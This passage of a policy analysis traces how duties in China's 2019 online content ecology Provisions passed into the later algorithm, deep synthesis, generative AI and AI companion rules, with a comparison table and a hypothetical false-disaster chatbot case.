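In November 2024 the CAC started a campaign on recommendation algorithms and related systems. Its demands went beyond the 2019 Provisions. They included requirements on delivery timetables and "healthy" content for children and elderly users, according to Fortune (2024). MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reported that by May 2025 the CAC claimed some results but still found poorly working features and low-quality recommendations, and said closer oversight would follow.

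Most of the changes users can see are new controls. According to a November 2026 review by the Cyberspace Administration of China, major platforms have added "not interested" buttons and ways to manage the interests an algorithm has inferred. Some have tools that assess whether a user is in an "information cocoon", a problem People's Daily complained about in 2017, and let the user leave it with one click. Platforms have also developed ways to spread out similar items and supply more varied content.

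These controls give some practical meaning to the "user choice" that Article 12 requires but does not define. Their effect is harder to judge, because the CAC's review lists features but does not cover how many people use them or whether those users' feeds become more varied. Most people probably leave the settings alone, and if so, the automatic spread of content matters more than the controls.

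Regulation of algorithms has since moved further from content. In January 2026 the party's cyberspace commission issued a trial list of prohibited algorithm practices for platforms that provide everyday services. Authorities also pressed several platforms to make 63 improvements to how they assign orders, estimate times, protect safety and charge commission. The 2019 Provisions do not cover these subjects.

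### Since the Politburo session

On 28 November 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on governing the online ecosystem. Xi said that a party unable to master the internet would be unable to stay in power for long. He asked for tighter guidance and constraints on platforms, independent media accounts and the agencies that manage online creators, so that they would willingly become "spreaders of positive energy". This is a stronger demand on platforms than the encouragement in Article 11, but the speech did not change the Provisions.

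A year later, Yang Dong, dean of the law school at Renmin University, argued in Qiushi that abuses keep coming back because platforms run the markets in which they also compete, everyone involved earns money from traffic, and the rules are scattered among different laws and departments. In a study of trending lists, Wu Feng and Wang Bo (2025) similarly blame opaque algorithms, trade in attention and slow regulation. They recommend labelling paid entries with their prices and licensing the lists.

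The penalties make the money argument persuasive. Yang cites a 5.179 billion yuan penalty that the market regulator imposed on a platform in July 2026 for abusing its dominant position, whereas a company can expect a warning for a first breach of the 2019 Provisions' trending-list ban.

The government has regulated creators' agencies first. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments published rules, effective 1 September, for companies that plan, produce, distribute or market content for creators' accounts, or act as their agents. Article 17 forbids agencies and the creators they sign to organise, incite, carry out or assist online abuse. The 2019 Provisions already treat an agency that makes or posts content as a producer, but they apply less clearly to an agency that does neither. Under Article 17, selling instructions for exposing someone's personal details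 could now count as assisting abuse.

In July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China redrafted the State Council's internet measures. If adopted, the draft would put all three of the Provisions' content categories into a State Council regulation, which ranks above the Provisions. The draft's Article 23 covers encouraged information and Article 24 covers prohibited information. Article 25 covers negative information and bans showing it in prominent positions.

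The draft defines negative information differently from the 2019 list. It names hype about major policies, emergencies and major legal cases, as well as content that may harm minors, and leaves the category open. It doesn't mention clickbait or celebrity gossip. But the consequences are stricter. The 2019 text requires platforms to "deal with" negative information when they find it, while Article 27 of the draft, read literally, requires them to stop transmitting it and take steps such as deleting or blocking it. The draft would also forbid influential public accounts to make or spread it, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026).

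The draft would also create a blacklist of serious offenders, whom regulators could restrict or ban from providing internet information services. The 2019 Provisions already allow industry bans for serious violations. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News that sharing the list across departments and platforms would help stop offenders from reopening under a new company name. In its summary of the draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China also lists limits on account functions and bans on registering new users among the new or improved measures. It says the penalties will be consistent with the amended Cybersecurity Law.

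On 1 December 2026 Zhuang still listed revising the measures as work to be done. The 2019 Provisions themselves do not appear to have been amended. In its November review, the CAC credits them with introducing the idea of "ecosystem governance" into Chinese regulation and mentions no revision. If the State Council adopts the draft unchanged, the CAC will have good reason to revise the Provisions, because the two texts would define negative information differently and the State Council's would prevail.

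## How its duties passed into the algorithm and AI rules, 2021 to 2026

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the main case for treating the 2019 Provisions as a precursor of China's AI rules, seeing a rough preview of the later rules in them and in the audiovisual rules of November 2019. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) works backwards from the finished rules. It breaks each one into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for the source of each in events, party ideology, public debate or the bureaucracy.

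Unusual terms are the easiest to trace. "Algorithmic recommendation" can be traced to the press attacks on Toutiao in 2017. "Deep synthesis" can be traced to a May 2020 report in which the in-house think tank of Tencent, the owner of WeChat, argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology. Chinese state media had never used "deep synthesis" before then.

According to Sheehan, the CAC replaced its first attempts so soon because Chinese technology regulators often issue a rule quickly, find out what it lacks and then issue another. The audiovisual rules were probably a hurried response to Zao, a face-swapping app that topped Apple's Chinese app store in August 2019, and their scope was vague. The 2019 Provisions covered algorithms in too little detail. COVID-19 then delayed further work. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes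 in its five-year plan for legislation, and the CAC published draft algorithm rules in August 2021.

Tracing texts this way can mislead, because two similar rules may both have copied a third. Sheehan also overstates the 2019 text at one point, describing it as requiring platforms to use algorithms to "actively present" positive information. The Chinese text only encourages this. Making it an obligation was one of the biggest changes the CAC made in 2021.

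China Law Translate supplies much of the English text for such comparisons, including translations of the final deep synthesis and generative AI rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) links to a chart comparing the draft and final versions of the generative AI rules. The chart covers only that one rule, so it provides no evidence about the 2019 Provisions. China Law Translate's founder, Jeremy Daum, told DigiChina that the ban on fake news in the algorithm rules parallels Article 11 of the audiovisual rules. That parallel doesn't show that one derives from the other, and it doesn't involve the 2019 Provisions.

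Practising lawyers may begin their accounts of AI regulation with rules later than the 2019 Provisions. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, begin their overview with the algorithm rules that took effect in 2022.

### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC and three other agencies signed the algorithm rules on 31 December 2021. Article 6 repeats almost exactly two phrases from Article 11 of the 2019 Provisions, on keeping to a mainstream value orientation and improving recommendation mechanisms. But providers now "shall" do both, and must also spread "positive energy". Article 11 of the new rules also requires them to actively present content that fits mainstream values on first screens, trending searches, charts and pop-ups. This settled the argument over whether promotion was a duty, at least for services that use algorithms. The rules define those services broadly, including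 ranking, search filtering and content generation.

Article 11 also copies the 2019 requirement for human intervention and user choice nearly word for word. Sheehan reads it as an instruction to intervene manually in trending lists so that they match mainstream values. Yet Article 14 forbids providers from manipulating charts or controlling trending searches to influence public opinion or avoid supervision. Staff must therefore steer the lists towards approved content but not for the company's own ends, and the rules contain no test for distinguishing the two.

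Article 17 made user choice much more concrete. It requires providers to offer either recommendations that don't use personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users must be able to choose or delete the tags that personalise their feeds, and they can get an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the switch-off rule a world first. But providers need to offer only one of the two options, so they could comply with a feed that an algorithm still ranks by general popularity.

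The 2019 content categories reappear in Article 10 of the algorithm rules, which prohibits providers from recording keywords for illegal or negative information as a user's interests or using them as tags for recommendations. For example, a video app may not label someone a fan of celebrity scandals and then recommend more videos about scandals. This is more specific than the 2019 requirement for a compliant "recommendation model".

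Article 9 of the algorithm rules contains the clearest link to the 2019 Provisions. When a provider finds illegal information, it must stop transmission, delete the material, prevent its spread, keep records and report it. It must handle negative information under the relevant "online information content ecology" rules, in DigiChina's translation. The Chinese phrase is nearly the title of the 2019 Provisions. The CAC therefore did not need to define negative information again, and any change it makes to the 2019 list will also change what the algorithm rules require. Because Article 9 refers to "relevant" rules in general, it could also cover later rules on the same subject.

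The penalties also link the algorithm rules to the 2019 Provisions. Article 31 allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches such as using forbidden tags or failing to offer a switch-off option, if the company refuses to correct them or the case is serious. It applies only where no higher law sets a penalty. Article 32 covers failures to promote mainstream values or deal with negative information. It sets no fine of its own and refers regulators to other laws and departmental rules. The 2019 Provisions are one of these rules, and they provide for talks, warnings and suspensions.

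### Deep synthesis

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. Officials signed them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the rules cover chatbots because their definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer dialogue.

Article 10 requires providers to review, by technical or manual means, both what users enter and what the system produces. In 2019 the CAC told platforms to review posts and comments, which people write for others to see. The new duty extends to private requests and answers that only the user may see.

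Providers must also keep a database of features for recognising illegal and negative content, an idea from Article 9 of the algorithm rules. When they find either kind, they must deal with it, store records and report it promptly, much as under Article 10 of the 2019 Provisions. But they must also act against the user, for example by issuing a warning, restricting functions, or suspending or closing the account. The 2019 text required such steps only against producers of illegal information. On a literal reading, a crime writer who asks for a gruesome murder scene now risks a warning, because gore is on the negative list. A sensible provider would probably ignore the case, though the newer rule does not exempt it.

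The rules do not define negative information, and the 2019 list is the obvious definition to use. They contain no duty to promote encouraged information. Their Article 4 requires the "correct political direction", but that phrase comes from Article 4 of the audiovisual rules.

### Generative AI

The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought chatbots might never achieve. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires only that providers take effective measures to make both more accurate.

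Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold socialist core values and bans content such as incitement to subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Most of this overlaps with the 2019 illegal list, but the wording is closer to the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. For example, Article 4 and that law both mention inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, which the 2019 list omits. So the overlap is weak evidence that the drafters worked from the 2019 Provisions.

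The list in Article 4 ends with "fake and harmful information", which is a different term in Chinese from "negative information". In the Cyberspace Administration of China's original text, the whole list covers content "prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", and it does not include clickbait or gossip. Article 14, on how providers must respond to problems, likewise mentions only illegal content. They must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training and report to the authorities.

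The 2023 text therefore omits the negative category, but chatbot companies still have a duty to resist negative information, because Article 9 makes them responsible as "producers of online information content". The 2019 Provisions created that role and attached the duty to it. Zou and Zhang, scholars in Sydney and Beijing, describe the measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content, and Article 9's use of this role fits that description.

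The producer role is weaker than it appears, because producers of negative information face no specific sanction. The sanction for illegal information also fits chatbots badly, because the platform imposes it on the producer, and a chatbot company may be both. The deep synthesis rules are a firmer basis for regulating chatbots, since they still apply to them and require providers to act on negative content.

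One negative item, incitement to discriminate, did survive, but as a duty about how companies build and run models rather than what people post. Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires providers to prevent discrimination by region, sex, age and several other characteristics when they design algorithms, select training data and run the service.

The table shows what happened to each duty, with article numbers in brackets. "Dropped" means only that a later rule does not repeat the duty, since the 2019 Provisions remain in force. For duties that first appeared after 2019, the later columns compare each rule with the one before it.

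| Duty | Recommendation algorithms, 2021 | Deep synthesis, 2022 | Generative AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote approved content (encouraged in 2019, 11) | Tightened: mandatory (6, 11) | Dropped | Dropped, though Article 5 encourages "positive" output |
| Keep out illegal information (6, 10) | Copied (6) | Copied (6) | Copied (4) |
| Deal with illegal information and report it (10) | Tightened: stop its spread (9) | Copied (10) | Tightened: retrain the model (14) |
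| Deal with negative information and report it (10) | Copied by reference (9) | Tightened: act against users (10) | Dropped |
| No negative information in key positions (11) | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Human intervention in recommendations (12) | Copied (11) | Dropped | Dropped |
| User choice (12) | Tightened: opt-outs and tags (17) | Dropped | Dropped |
| Complaints channel (16) | Tightened: response times (22) | Tightened: response times (12) | Tightened: response times (15) |
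| Label synthetic content | New (9) | Tightened (16, 17) | Copied by reference (12) |
| Review prompts and outputs | None | New (10) | None |
| File algorithms with the CAC | New (24) | Copied (19) | Copied (17) |
| Manage training data | None | New (14) | Tightened (7) |
| Protect workers whom algorithms schedule | New (20) | None | None |

### Duties with other origins

The audiovisual rules are less well known than the Provisions but had more influence on the later regulation of synthetic media. The Cyberspace Administration of China and two other departments issued them on 18 November 2019, and the labelling duty comes from them. Article 11 requires a conspicuous label on unreal audio or video made with deep learning or virtual reality, and bans using either technology to make fake news. Under Article 12, a service that finds unlabelled material must stop transmitting it until it has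 a label. The 2021 algorithm rules repeat that procedure for any synthetic information. The deep synthesis rules add a mark that does not interfere with use, alongside visible labels for content that might mislead the public. Their duty to rebut rumours also comes directly from Article 13 of the audiovisual rules.

The worker protections have nothing to do with content. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation of food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet the short delivery times set by their apps. It drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Advisers who helped draft the algorithm rules told Sheehan that the rules protect workers' pay and rest because of the article. Their account is stronger evidence of origin than similar wording would be.

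The algorithm registry was new in 2021. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details within ten working days of starting, including the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The CAC then publishes a limited version of each filing. The deep synthesis and generative AI rules both reuse the registry, which Sheehan compares to scaffolding for later regulation.

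The algorithm rules created this filing duty, but the test that triggers it is older. China Justice Observer lists a 2018 rule requiring security assessments of services with public-opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, treats the algorithm rules as the source of the trigger.

The 2019 Provisions deal with content once someone has made it and do not cover training data. The deep synthesis rules require providers to keep training data secure and to follow the rules on personal information. The 2023 measures also require them to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and take steps to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

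### A false disaster story, in 2019 and 2023

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a river town, and it falsely answers that a dam there burst overnight and killed two hundred people.

The 2019 text leaves it unclear who is responsible. The company could count as a producer because its system made the answer, but it could also argue that it only supplied a tool. The answer is also hard to classify. Article 6 covers spreading rumours and disrupting economic and social order, which one message to one reader hardly does. The negative-content item on disasters covers improper comment, which does not describe an invented event well. The rules apply clearly only if the user posts the story on a social network. The user is then a producer, and the network must deal with the post immediately, record it and report it.

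The 2023 measures make the company responsible from the start, as the producer. If the story is false information of a kind the law prohibits, the company must stop the chatbot from generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it. A single private answer may not meet that threshold, in which case the company has only the general duty to improve accuracy. The threshold is much easier to meet if thousands of people get the same answer and some start to evacuate.

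The duty in Article 14 begins when the provider "discovers" illegal content. The deep synthesis rules require providers to review outputs, so they largely cannot avoid this duty by not looking. The rules also require providers to rebut false information that people have used their services to make or spread. If a user deliberately asked for a fake disaster report to post online, the provider would also have to act against the user, for instance by limiting the account.

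If a dam burst and a chatbot gave an accurate but lurid account of the bodies, Article 4 of the 2023 measures would probably not apply. The account could still be negative information under the 2019 list, and the provider would then have to deal with it under the deep synthesis rules.

### Labels, training data and companions

The labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 require labels based on whether AI made an item, not on the 2019 content categories. A harmless AI-generated cartoon needs a label as much as a slanderous fake does. Platforms sort what they carry into confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. Asia Growth Partners includes the measures among the rules that refer back to the algorithm registry, so they are linked mainly to the later AI rules.

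China's national cybersecurity standards committee reused the categories in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document published in February 2024. It defines "illegal and negative information" as the eleven illegal and nine negative kinds of content in the 2019 Provisions. Under the document, developers should assess a source before collecting training data from it, and should not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or negative. A site full of horror fiction or celebrity gossip could fail this test even if all of it were legal. For output, the document uses a separate list of 31 risks, beginning with violations of socialist core values. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

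The 2026 rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July, cover chatbots that offer lasting emotional interaction. According to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), the December 2025 draft was fairly close to the 2019 list of illegal content, with bans on obscenity, gambling, violence and insult. Summaries of the final bans begin with national security and the overthrow of the socialist system, in wording that again resembles that of the Cybersecurity Law.

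One ban in the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2026 rules comes close to the 2019 negative list. Services may not generate content for minors that could lead them to imitate unsafe acts, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits. The eighth item of the 2019 list uses the same words for unsafe acts and bad habits, but has breaches of social morality in place of extreme emotions. The wording may have come indirectly, through the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, which contain similar language and rank above the 2019 Provisions. Article 1 of the 2026 rules cites those regulations, according to a Japanese translation.

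The remaining bans concern harms that the 2019 categories were not designed to describe. Providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. A reviewer could read every message in such a conversation and find nothing illegal or negative, because the harm builds over weeks. The rules therefore regulate the conversation as a whole. Providers must issue a reminder after two hours of continuous use and intervene when a user is in extreme distress, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).
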